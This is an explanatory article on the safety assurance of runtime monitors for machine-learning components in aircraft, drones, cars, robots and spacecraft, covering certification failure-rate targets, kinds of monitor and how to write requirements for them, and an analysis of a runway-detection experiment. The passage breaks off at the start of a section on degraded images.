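# Safety assurance of research-stage AI monitors in autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and spacecraft

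## What AI monitors do and what safety certification asks for

An AI monitor is a component that checks the output of a machine-learning system while the system is running, and blocks the output when it is probably wrong. Engineers are developing such monitors for aircraft, cars, drones, robots and spacecraft, where a wrong output can injure people or wreck the machine. A typical case is camera-based landing, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway in each image from the aircraft's camera, and the aircraft computes its position from the box. The box is sometimes in the wrong place, so a monitor examines the image or the network's internal values and accepts or rejects the box. After a rejection, the aircraft needs a simpler fallback, such as climbing away.

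An aviation authority approving this arrangement will want to know how often the network will misplace the runway and the monitor will accept the result. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried three monitors together on synthetic landing images, and the share of images with an accepted error fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. That is a real gain for a prototype, but the error rate is still far above what an authority would accept on a passenger aircraft. The researchers consider the system unfit for safety-critical use because the monitors also reject too many good images.

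The network in this example is a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data. A *monitor* watches a learned component or its surroundings during operation and flags or blocks unsafe behaviour. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists "safety kernel", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" as other names for a monitor. It describes simplicity as a defining trait of monitors, since a simple component is easier to make reliable.

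The rest of the basic vocabulary comes from safety engineering. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines *harm* as injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as an aircraft descending towards the grass beside the runway. The misplaced box is a cause of this hazard, but the same box may be harmless at three miles and deadly at three hundred feet. *Risk* combines how often the harm occurs with how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. That level changes over time, and the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than airline passengers do now.

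*Verification* checks whether engineers built the system to its specification. *Validation* checks whether they specified the right system for the job. A runway detector could pass every test in its specification and still fail validation if the specification left out a kind of runway that the airline uses. *Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the rules that apply to it. The National Academies note that developers always need evidence that they meet the relevant requirements, but only some sectors and jurisdictions require formal certification.

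### From hazards to a tolerable failure rate

In conventional safety engineering, engineers start by listing the hazards, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each, and choose measures to reduce the risk. They write those measures as safety requirements, design the system to meet them, then verify and validate it. After release, they watch it for degradation. In this process, the tolerable failure rate does not depend on what the technology can do.

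Severity also determines a component's *assurance level*, which sets how much rigour and evidence it needs. One widely used scale has four safety integrity levels. The National Academies suggest that a traffic light might need level 1 and an electronic flight control system level 4, although aircraft makers use a separate scale in practice. Higher levels require more redundancy, harder testing and tighter limits on design and use.

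For large aeroplanes, US regulations require that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, turns such phrases into orders of magnitude:

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest tolerable probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
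| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure has a surprisingly rough origin. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It guessed that system failures caused a tenth of them, which gave a budget of one in ten million for all such failures together. Checking that total for every aircraft was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and shared the budget equally:

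10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

None of these inputs was a precise measurement. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but a calculated probability below one in a billion does not show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours, so a failure at the limit would have somewhat less than a one in ten chance of ever occurring in the fleet.

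A runway detector is used in the last few minutes of a flight. When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies its risk limit per flight rather than per flight hour, so an applicant cannot average the risk over a long cruise. The allowed risk of misplacing the runway is therefore the same for a ten-hour flight as for a one-hour flight.

The FAA's guidance also covers the question of detector and monitor failing together, in terms that predate machine learning. If a failure is catastrophic when nothing announces it, then the combination of the failure and the missing announcement must be extremely improbable. For the landing camera this means

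P(undetected error) = P(detector wrong) × P(monitor accepts, given that the detector is wrong).

Suppose the detector made a dangerous error on one landing in a thousand. To bring that rate down to one in a billion, the monitor could miss only one in a million of those errors. The monitors in the runway experiment missed about half of the detector's errors, counted per image. The target would be less strict if a pilot could see the runway and take over in time, because the FAA lets applicants account for the crew's ability to notice and correct a failure, but the analysis would still need to include a target.

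The second factor in the formula is a conditional probability, which many optimistic calculations get wrong. A monitor that catches 99% of faults in general may catch far fewer of the faults that fool the detector, because fog, for example, can blur the runway for both. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and it lists a sensor that feeds several systems as a possible common cause. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic. Sharing one camera between a detector and its monitor therefore raises an objection to the design as well as to the calculated probability.

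The FAA also expects applicants to assess false alarms and other unwanted alerts. It expects them to treat the loss of a warning function as a failure in itself, and to classify it as major unless they can show otherwise.

### Tracing requirements to code and tests

Failure rates suit parts that wear out or break, but software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code that were present from the start. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple systems by testing every case. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA accepts *development assurance* instead, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. This work must be more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

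Safety certification depends on traceability. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in its software handbook, requires project managers to maintain two-way links between system hazards, software requirements, design, code, test procedures and known defects. Teams usually keep these links in a large table. NASA explains that an engineer can start at a test case and read left to find the test specification and then the parent requirement.

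For the hazard of landing with the wheels up, the requirement might be that a warning sounds below 500 feet unless the wheels are down. A programmer writes a condition that compares the altitude with 500 and reads the wheel sensors. A tester enters 499 feet with the wheels up and expects the warning, then enters 501 feet and expects silence. Anyone reviewing the code can trace the warning to the line that produces it and question any line that has no requirement behind it. Testers also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run, to find code that no test has reached.

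### Why a learned component breaks the chain

Nobody can write the corresponding condition for "there is a runway in this image", which is why developers use a neural network. They collect labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its answers mostly match the labels. The National Academies consider the set of training examples to be the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image.

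Engineers can still trace a hazard to a requirement, such as a maximum error in the runway's position, and trace the requirement to a test. But they can't trace the requirement to specific lines of code. If the network misplaces a runway, no line of code is at fault, and a reviewer who opens the network's file finds only numbers. Structural coverage also stops being a useful measure of testing. Almost every image passes through the same arithmetic, so a test on one image can produce nearly full coverage but give very little evidence of how the network will handle another.

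Safety assurance then depends much more on testing, which assumes that a network that is right on two similar images will also be right on an image between them. This is often true, but the National Academies reproduce a well-known counterexample in which a change too small for a person to notice makes a network label a school bus as an ostrich. A network can also give the right answer for a bad reason. One system that seemed to tell bears from dogs was relying on the snow in the background, and a test set with the same snowy bears would not have revealed this.

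Rare situations are another problem, probably the worst one for certification. Training usually minimises the average error, so a network can do well overall while doing badly on the uncommon cases where catastrophic failures go unnoticed. The network's own confidence score is a poor warning because neural networks can return wrong answers with high confidence, as Ferreira and colleagues point out.

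Neither of the two established routes to assurance covers a wrong runway box, because the error is neither a random breakdown with a known failure rate, like a cracked valve, nor a mistake that a reviewer can find and correct in a program's code. In 2021, the aviation standards body EUROCAE published *ER-022*, a gap analysis of why existing standards cannot reliably be used to certify AI. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were still drafting the standard meant to fill the gap.

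A National Academies committee notes that an error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image labelling, while engineers build critical subsystems to fail at rates below one in a billion. The committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close that gap. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 5% is per image and failure targets such as the FAA's are per hour. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at a 5% error rate about 1,800 of them would be wrong. Most of those errors might do no harm if the next image corrects them, or they might come in one unbroken run during the final approach. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how errors cluster and how the aircraft responds to them. The committee still seems right that the system around the network has to make up the difference.

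Monitors are appealing because one with a few fixed rules can go through the conventional process of requirements, code and tests, even though the network it monitors cannot. Many monitors, however, are also trained on data, which creates the same difficulty for the monitor. The National Academies found that developers of components that detect novel inputs, or departures from the intended operating conditions, must assume that their data vary in all the ways that will matter in service. Developers cannot check this assumption before deployment.

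Part of the mismatch is cultural. Machine-learning researchers tend to look for methods that work across many environments, and they often leave the intended environment implicit in their data. Safety engineers start by writing down the operating conditions. The National Academies describe minimal contact between the two communities, and their study's most important finding is the need to reconcile the communities' methods, standards and cultures. They also write that machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks.

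### Who has to be convinced

Who assesses the safety evidence depends on the machine. For cars, a national authority in the European Union approves each model before sale, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and the regulator can force a recall afterwards. Drone flights above a certain level of risk need approval from a civil aviation authority. Makers of industrial robots mostly declare conformity themselves, although European law can require an outside body to assess some high-risk machines. For spacecraft, the agency or company running the mission uses its own reviews to decide whether to accept the risk to the craft, while governments license launch and re-entry to protect the public.

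These approvers may want the evidence presented as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use. They may also ask for the system's technology readiness level, a rating from one to nine of how far the technology has been demonstrated. A table of detection rates on a dataset provides neither, so a team whose monitor has halved the errors on a set of test images still has to work out what to add before that result counts as safety evidence.

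## Choosing a monitor and writing its requirements

No monitor can directly carry out the obvious requirement, "Reject the output when it is wrong", because the right answer is not available on board. An aircraft with another exact source for the runway's position would not need the camera. A monitor has to check something else that tends to go with errors, so a team must first choose what to check.

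### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues divide monitors by what they check. *Operational design domain (ODD) monitors* check whether operating conditions are within the stated limits a learned component was designed for, such as daylight and a roll angle below 10 degrees. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors* compare inputs with the network's training data and flag those that differ. *Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors* look for signs of a wrong answer in the network's internal values or output. An input is OMS if this particular network gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data.

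An image can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose every training image shows a runway surrounded by grass. A clear midday approach to a desert airport meets all the operating conditions, so the image is inside the ODD, but it is OOD because the runway is surrounded by sand. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter coats. If the network still handles the sand or the coats correctly, rejecting the image is a false alarm. A dog on the road is a harder case if the network has no category for dogs, because none of its possible outputs is correct.

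A network can also misplace the box on a clear image of an ordinary runway, similar to those in its training set. Engineers can rarely find out why, unless an attacker has altered the image. Such an image should not trigger an ODD or OOD monitor, so only an OMS monitor has a chance of catching the error.

Training data may not match the ODD either. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic images in their training set against the ODD they had written and found that only 64% were inside it. They removed the rest before training. An OOD monitor fitted to the full set would have treated thousands of approaches outside the ODD as normal.

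Labels in the research literature are unreliable on this point. Many published "OOD detectors" read the network's internal values, and an unusual value can come from an unusual image or from an error in processing a normal one. Dario and colleagues therefore count these methods as OMS monitors. A team choosing one should check how often it catches the network's wrong answers, because a good score at distinguishing datasets does not measure this.

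### Checking position and attitude

The ODD monitor in the runway experiment compares six numbers with fixed limits. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path descending at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline. Roll and yaw must stay between −10 and 10 degrees, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. Satellite navigation can supply the position, and inertial sensors can supply the attitude. If any number is outside its range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

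The written ODD also required clear daylight, no fog or rain, distinctive runway markings and an unobstructed view. The dataset had no weather records, so the monitor checked only the six numbers. An aircraft on a perfect approach in thick fog would have passed. This kind of gap is easy to miss, because "we monitor the ODD" suggests that every condition is checked.

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center faced similar practical questions. Their paper, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describes a network that looks for people on a drone's landing pad. The drone could fly up to 100 metres high at 15 metres per second, but the network was limited to heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical, because people appear as only a few pixels from higher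 up and speed blurs the image. The team chose these limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. Satellite navigation gives height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracts the terrain height given by a map to get the drone's height above the ground. An error in the map therefore makes the monitor's height reading wrong.

Some conditions, such as worn lane markings or sleet, have no convenient sensor. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can recognise 232 such road conditions without special training. The best prompts split the job among five "experts", for signs, markings, scenery, weather and conditions that tend to cause trouble. Each expert was given definitions and told to reason step by step before answering.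 An engineer can add a condition by writing a sentence, but the check depends on a very large learned component, which makes it harder to certify than simple fixed rules. The 232-condition test set also has only ten images per condition, mostly in daytime, and it measures only how often the model finds the labelled condition, so falsely reporting other conditions doesn't lower the score.

### Comparing images with the training set

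The German Aerospace Center's OOD monitor, which Dario and colleagues adapted for runways, reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1:

1. *Brightness* is the average pixel value after conversion to grey, divided by 255.
2. *Saturation* is the average strength of colour, also divided by 255.
3. *Entropy* measures how varied the grey levels are, as a stand-in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), and dividing by its maximum of 8 brings it into the range from 0 to 1.
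4. *Edges* is the share of pixels where the image changes sharply. A standard filter highlights these changes, and the monitor counts every pixel whose filtered value is at least 25.

The developers compute the four numbers for every training image and fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to each set of values. They then set limits that exclude the extremes, for example the outermost 1%, where there were too few training examples to trust the network. In flight, the monitor computes the same numbers for each new image and rejects the image if any number is outside its limits.

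Torens and colleagues tested the idea by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the drone's camera lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge value stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape on and at or above 0.1 without it, so it completely separated the blurred images from the clear ones. The other three properties alone would have missed the fault, which is a good reason to choose properties by working through the ways a camera can fail.

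The cut-off also makes some false alarms unavoidable. If a team removes 1% from both ends of all four ranges, the monitor can reject up to 8% of images exactly like those in the training set. One alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, a single distance from the centre of the training data that accounts for correlations between the properties. A monitor that uses it can reject an image whose brightness and contrast are each normal but unusual in combination.

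None of these numbers measures what is in the picture. A motorway and a runway can have the same brightness and density of edges. *Autoencoders* are networks that learn to compress training images and rebuild them, and an image they rebuild badly is probably unlike the training images. Ferreira and colleagues think autoencoders are more likely than the simpler measurements to detect unusual content, but warn that two networks may learn different features from the same images, so the detector may still work on an image that the autoencoder rebuilds badly.

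### Boxing in the internal values

The OMS monitor in the runway experiment uses *box abstraction*. The detector is a neural network, and each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The developers run the trained detector on its training images and record the activations just before the output for every bounding box it draws. They discard the records from wrong bounding boxes, divide the rest into groups of similar records, and store the lowest and highest value of each activation in each group. Each group's ranges define a box with one dimension per activation.

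In a network with only two activations, the first might range from 2 to 5 on correct detections and the second from −1 to 3. The monitor would then accept a new detection with values 4 and 0, which is inside the box, and reject one with values 4 and 7, which is outside. Grouping helps because one box around two separate clusters would also enclose the space between them, which contains no correct detections.

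The check is fast and does not require retraining the detector. It fails when an error produces ordinary activations, which happened often when Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. It also needs a detection, so if the network finds no runway, there are no activations to compare and another check must detect the missing box. Dario and colleagues run the ODD and OOD monitors first to filter out bad conditions and damaged images, then run the OMS monitor on what remains.

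### Confidence, disagreement and consistency

Most detectors already come with a crude monitor, because they attach a *confidence score* to each output and discard those below a threshold (0.695 in the runway experiment). This check requires almost nothing extra, but it misses wrong outputs that score above the threshold.

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, so that disagreement between them serves as a warning. Developers can instead run one network several times with random parts switched off, which takes less computation. Either method can reveal that an image is ambiguous, but networks trained on the same incomplete data can agree on the same wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues judge that current methods of estimating uncertainty are either too slow for real-time use or too unreliable for safety-critical systems.

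*Consistency checks* compare an output with earlier outputs or with what is physically possible. A runway box that jumps across the image between two frames must be wrong in at least one of them. An expert has to write these checks for each application, and they miss steady errors, such as a box that stays on a parallel taxiway for the whole approach.

*Conformal prediction* uses past data to set limits that keep the rate of one kind of error below a known ceiling. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, gives each moment of a run a failure score. It uses successful runs to set a time-varying alarm threshold that, say, 95% of them never cross. If new runs are statistically interchangeable with the old ones, at most about 5% of successful runs will set off an alarm.

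The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It does not mean that a run with an alarm has a 95% chance of failing. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. The guarantee also depends on the runs being interchangeable. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets a similar limit from successful runs on tasks in its training set, so the guarantee does not carry over to a new task.

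### Rules about time

Many safety rules concern order and timing, which a limit on a single reading cannot express. *Temporal logic* expresses such rules by adding operators to ordinary logic, including □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually".

The German Aerospace Center's drone had a rule that suits this notation. A timer restarted at each waypoint and raised a warning if the drone took too long to reach the next one. With example values of 60 seconds and 5 metres, the rule becomes

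□ ( new target → ◇[0, 60 s] distance to target < 5 m )

This requires the drone to come within 5 metres of each new target within 60 seconds of receiving it. On the test flight, the timer showed that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came within 5 metres of the last one.

A monitor checking a formula like this cannot report a violation until the 60 seconds are over, because the drone might still arrive before then. A team that needs an earlier warning has to write a stricter rule, such as requiring the distance to shrink in every 10-second period.

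Software can generate the monitor from the written rules. The drone team used RTLola, a language that treats each sensor as a stream of values and computes new streams from these streams, such as an average over the last five seconds. Engineers have also applied RTLola to a Volocopter electric aircraft, according to *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025). *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* describes a monitor for a neural network that tracks a centreline. That monitor uses another tool, R2U2, which combines temporal rules with probabilities.

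Requirements are harder to write when a system relies on cameras. A sensor can measure the distance to a target, but judging from an image whether the runway is clear takes another neural network, which can itself be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces such judgments with comparisons between images. A network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and the rule refers to the distance between the current embedding and that of a reference picture. An engineer can then write "the view stays close to these pictures of a clear runway until touchdown". The rule defines the timing exactly, but the meaning of "close" still depends on what the network learned.

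### Monitoring robots that follow written instructions

Some robot arms and cars now run on *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. A robot can make a hundred sensible movements and still fail at its task, so checking one image at a time does not suit these models well. Monitors for them follow the whole run instead. Most of the work on these monitors dates from 2025 and 2026.

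Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), runs two checks in parallel. The first compares the robot's successive plans, which overlap because the robot plans a short series of movements and then plans again before finishing it. If the plans differ strongly where they overlap, the robot is behaving erratically. A robot that consistently does the wrong thing passes this check, so a vision-language model also receives video of the run and answers questions about whether the task is progressing. Together the two checks caught over 97% of failures in Sentinel's own tests. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap check alone did no better than chance on a different robot model.

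Bhardwaj and colleagues read the progress of the task from the robot model's own activations. Their monitor is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that developers fit to predict one quantity, here the share of the task still to do. They record activations during successful runs and label each moment automatically. A moment halfway through a run gets the label 0.5. During operation, the monitor computes

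score = (w·z + b) − (1 − t/μ)

where z is the list of current activations, w and b are the fitted weights, t is the time since the start and μ is the average length of a successful run. The first bracket estimates how much of the task remains, and the second gives how much should remain by now. Suppose successful runs take 20 seconds on average. After 15 seconds a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, the score is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if this is above its threshold.

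The probe needs no examples of failure and takes a few hundredths of a millisecond on a graphics processor. A vision-language monitor with four billion parameters took about half a second on the same hardware, which is too slow for some hazards.

When the robot poured coffee beans, the probe scored a failing moment above a healthy one only 26% of the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers suspect that a few spilled beans fill so little of the image that the activations barely change. Any monitor that reads a model's activations may miss details that the model ignores. But the figure rose to 84% when the researchers trained the probe only on other tasks. With 20 test runs per task, neither figure is strong evidence.

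Other designs suit other needs:

- *Earlier warnings.* In simulation, the progress probe raised its alarms 60% of the way through a failed run on average. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, instead predict how the scene will develop if the robot carries out its proposed movement, and estimate the risk before it moves.
- *Closed controllers.* *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses only the camera images and the instruction, so a team can add it to a robot whose software it cannot open. It avoids sharing the controller's activations, though it may still share its cameras.
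- *Alarms that an engineer can explain.* *VLA-Scope* (2026) adds up separate contributions from the robot's movements and from its internal values, so a reviewer can tell which of them caused the alarm.
- *The type of failure.* A dropped glass and a stalled arm call for different responses. The probe in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) names the type, and on a real robot it was right about 55% of the time for familiar tasks. For new tasks it scored between 13% and 22%, where guessing would give 20%.

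Some driving models also write out their reasoning, which a monitor can check against the planned path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studied an NVIDIA model that writes a sentence such as "slow down for the red traffic light" and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The monitor uses a language model to judge whether the path matches the sentence. The judge made mistakes when given only raw coordinates, because following a bend looks like changing lanes, so the researchers also gave it the path relative to the lane.

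In a third of the 150 samples, the written reasoning was too unreliable to judge the path against, usually because it mentioned something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable samples, 26 had a path that did not match the reasoning, and 7 of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but most mismatches were false alarms, and the check misses a dangerous manoeuvre if the reasoning describes it too.

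### Deriving requirements from the safety argument

Safety engineers first decide what a monitor must achieve and then choose a technique that can do it. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not collide with people. Engineers can turn that objective into a rule that the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser, must always exceed the braking distance. The same rule would make a self-driving car brake for everything, because the laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving car. There is also no useful rule about individual pixels, so the car's requirement has to refer to the learned component that finds pedestrians. Ferreira and colleagues suggest narrowing that requirement to situations where an error is dangerous, which for obstacle detection depends on speed and distance.

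Two researchers at the University of York offer a more systematic method. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, start from the argument that the developers have already written for why the system is safe. They go through it claim by claim and ask what could happen in service to make each claim false. For every answer they define what to monitor, what to measure and what value should trigger a response. Their example is a self-driving car:

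| What the safety argument assumes | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector works as well in service as in testing | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | 10% above the rate in testing |
| The test images represent real conditions | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test data |
| The camera image drifts no faster than the design allows | Rate of drift | Faster than the design assumption |
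| The approved software is the one running | Version number | Any unapproved version |

The row about test images describes an OOD monitor, and its purpose is now clear because a reviewer can see which claim fails without it. Some of the other checks are records and procedures, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count as monitors. The method does not guarantee that a check is feasible. A fleet cannot count the pedestrians it missed unless something else detected them, such as a laser scanner or a person reviewing the video. The worked example is an illustration and does not yet include results from a real vehicle.

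### Training a monitor on degraded images

Another York team built a monitor around the question of how much degradation a network can tolerate. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, used a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy on clean images. They chose haze and blur as the likely threats. To simulate haze, they mixed each pixel x with a haze colour C:

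x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The image is unchanged when ε is 0, and only haze is left when ε is 1. They applied every combination of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images, which gave 25 sets with 102,750 images in total.

Next they measured the sign reader's accuracy on each set and used it to label the whole set. They labelled the 15 sets with at least 70% accuracy "normal operation", the seven between 40% and 70% as requiring a lower top speed, and the three below 40% as requiring a handover or a stop. Finally, they trained a second network to predict the label from the image alone. In service, this network doesn't need the true speed limit, and it can respond to haze and blur together even if each would be harmless alone.

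This monitor does not belong entirely to any of the three categories. It examines only the input, like an OOD monitor, but it was trained on the sign reader's errors, so it does not raise an alarm for a kind of haze in which the sign reader still reads signs correctly.

Its 92% accuracy needs careful reading because the label describes a set of images, and the sign reader may still misread up to 30% of the images in a "normal" set. Vardal and colleagues chose the thresholds for illustration, and a real project would derive them from its hazard analysis. They also shuffled the images before dividing them into training and test data, so differently degraded copies of the same photograph could appear in both. Dario and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping all images of a runway together. The artificial haze was also uniform, while real spray or fog is patchy.

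### One complete requirement

A usable requirement states the event, the probability of detecting it, the time allowed, the limit on false alarms and the conditions in which all this applies. For the runway detector it might read as follows, with numbers chosen for illustration:

> During an approach in the conditions below, if the runway box makes the aircraft's calculated position wrong by more than 10 metres sideways or 5 metres vertically in three consecutive images, the monitor shall reject the box within 0.5 seconds of the first of those images. It shall do this in at least 99.99% of approaches where such an error occurs. The monitor shall cause at most one unnecessary go-around per 1,000 approaches. The conditions are a single, fully visible runway with standard markings; clear daylight without fog or rain; a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway; and path and attitude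 angles within the limits of the ODD.

The *event* is an error in position, because that is what endangers the aircraft. Dario and colleagues counted a box as wrong if its overlap with the true runway was below 70% of their combined area. That measure is reasonable for research, but the same overlap can mean a much larger error in metres when the aircraft is far from the runway than when it is close.

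The *detection probability* comes from the hazard analysis. For example, the analysis might allow one undetected error in 10 million landings because the pilot can usually take over. If the detector errs on one landing in 1,000, the monitor may miss at most one in 10,000 of those errors.

The *time limit* depends on how far the aircraft travels before it can react. At 70 metres per second, it travels 35 metres in half a second. With ten images a second, the third image arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, which leaves 0.3 seconds of that half second for the computation and the signal. A vision-language model that needs half a second per answer would be too slow.

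The *false-alarm limit* is set per approach because an airline pays for go-arounds, and a rate per image can look misleadingly small. An approach from 3 nautical miles lasts about 77 seconds and produces almost 800 images. If a single rejection caused a go-around and false rejections were independent, the monitor could wrongly reject only about one good image in 800,000 and still meet the limit. Requiring three rejections in a row would allow a higher rate per image, but not as high as independence would suggest, because the glare that causes one false rejection is usually still there in the next image.

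The *conditions* repeat the full ODD, including the weather, so a second requirement must ensure that something detects when the aircraft leaves them. Otherwise, the 99.99% would stop applying in fog without warning.

The monitors in the runway experiment fall far short of this requirement, and the team cannot lower the 99.99% to match their performance. The team can instead make the detector err less often, add an independent source of position, or restrict the system to conditions where the pilot has more time to take over.

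## Measuring how much risk a monitor removes

To check a monitor against its requirement, a team runs it on inputs whose right answers it already knows. Each input has one of four outcomes, because the model is right or wrong and the monitor accepts or rejects. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of these outcomes, and Dario and colleagues used a simple version of them for the runway detector. Let f(x) be the model's output for image x, y the right answer, and m(x) the monitor's decision, which is 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept". For n images:

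- *Safety gain:* SG = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 1) / n
- *Residual hazard:* RH = (number of images with f(x) ≠ y and m(x) = 0) / n
- *Availability cost:* AC = (number of images with f(x) = y and m(x) = 1) / n

SG and RH add up to the model's own error rate, since the monitor either catches an error or misses it. Three more rates follow:

- Share of errors caught = SG / (SG + RH)
- Share of correct outputs rejected = AC / (1 − SG − RH)
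- Error rate among accepted outputs = RH / (1 − SG − AC)

The last rate shows whether a monitor detects errors or merely rejects many outputs. A monitor that ignored the image and rejected half of all outputs at random would halve the residual hazard, but the outputs it accepted would be wrong as often as before. In landing, an aircraft that goes around after a rejection comes back for another approach, so the risk per completed landing depends on how often the accepted outputs are wrong.

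### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues' images come from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches generated with Google Earth Studio. After removing images outside the ODD, the team had 6,410 training images of 22 runways and 1,458 validation images of 5 others. The detector was YOLOv5-n, a smaller version of a widely used object detector that is fast enough for real-time use. The team fine-tuned a pretrained copy for 20 passes through the data.

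The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, with one runway in each image. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. A match required a 70% overlap between the drawn box and the true one. Most applications require only 50%, so some of the errors here would count as correct elsewhere.

By this standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The team also reports that the detector found 78.1% of the runways. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because with one runway per image, the detector should be wrong on at least 21.9% of the images. The gap is too small to affect what follows.

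The team tested each monitor alone and in series with the others. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and is not in the paper.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
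| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors (0.097 / 0.202) but also rejected 39% of the correct outputs (0.311 / 0.798). They accepted 59.2% of all images, and 17.7% of those were wrong (0.105 / 0.592). The residual hazard therefore fell by about half, but an accepted runway box was only slightly more likely to be correct than an unmonitored one (82.3% compared with 79.8%).

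Because the safety gains of the three kinds of monitor nearly add up, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. Nearly additive gains are weak evidence for this, since monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors. When the OOD monitor was added to the other two, it rejected another 13% of the images. About 18% of those were errors, the same rate as among the images the other two had accepted, so rejecting images at random would have worked as well on this test set.

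The team used deliberately simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, so the experiment was not a fair test of what monitors can do, nor was it meant to be. Some of the rejections were correct by design, because the ODD monitor must reject any image taken outside the stated limits, even if the detector's output would have been correct. It rejected 20.5% of the test images for this reason. The detector was wrong on 19.6% of the images inside the limits. The other two monitors caught 33% of those errors and rejected 24% of the correct outputs, which is better than chance but far from useful.

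### Noise, blur and fog

In a second experiment the team damaged the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity each. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not have noticed anything. The team therefore tested only the other two. A selection of the results, converted into shares of errors and of correct outputs, looks like this:

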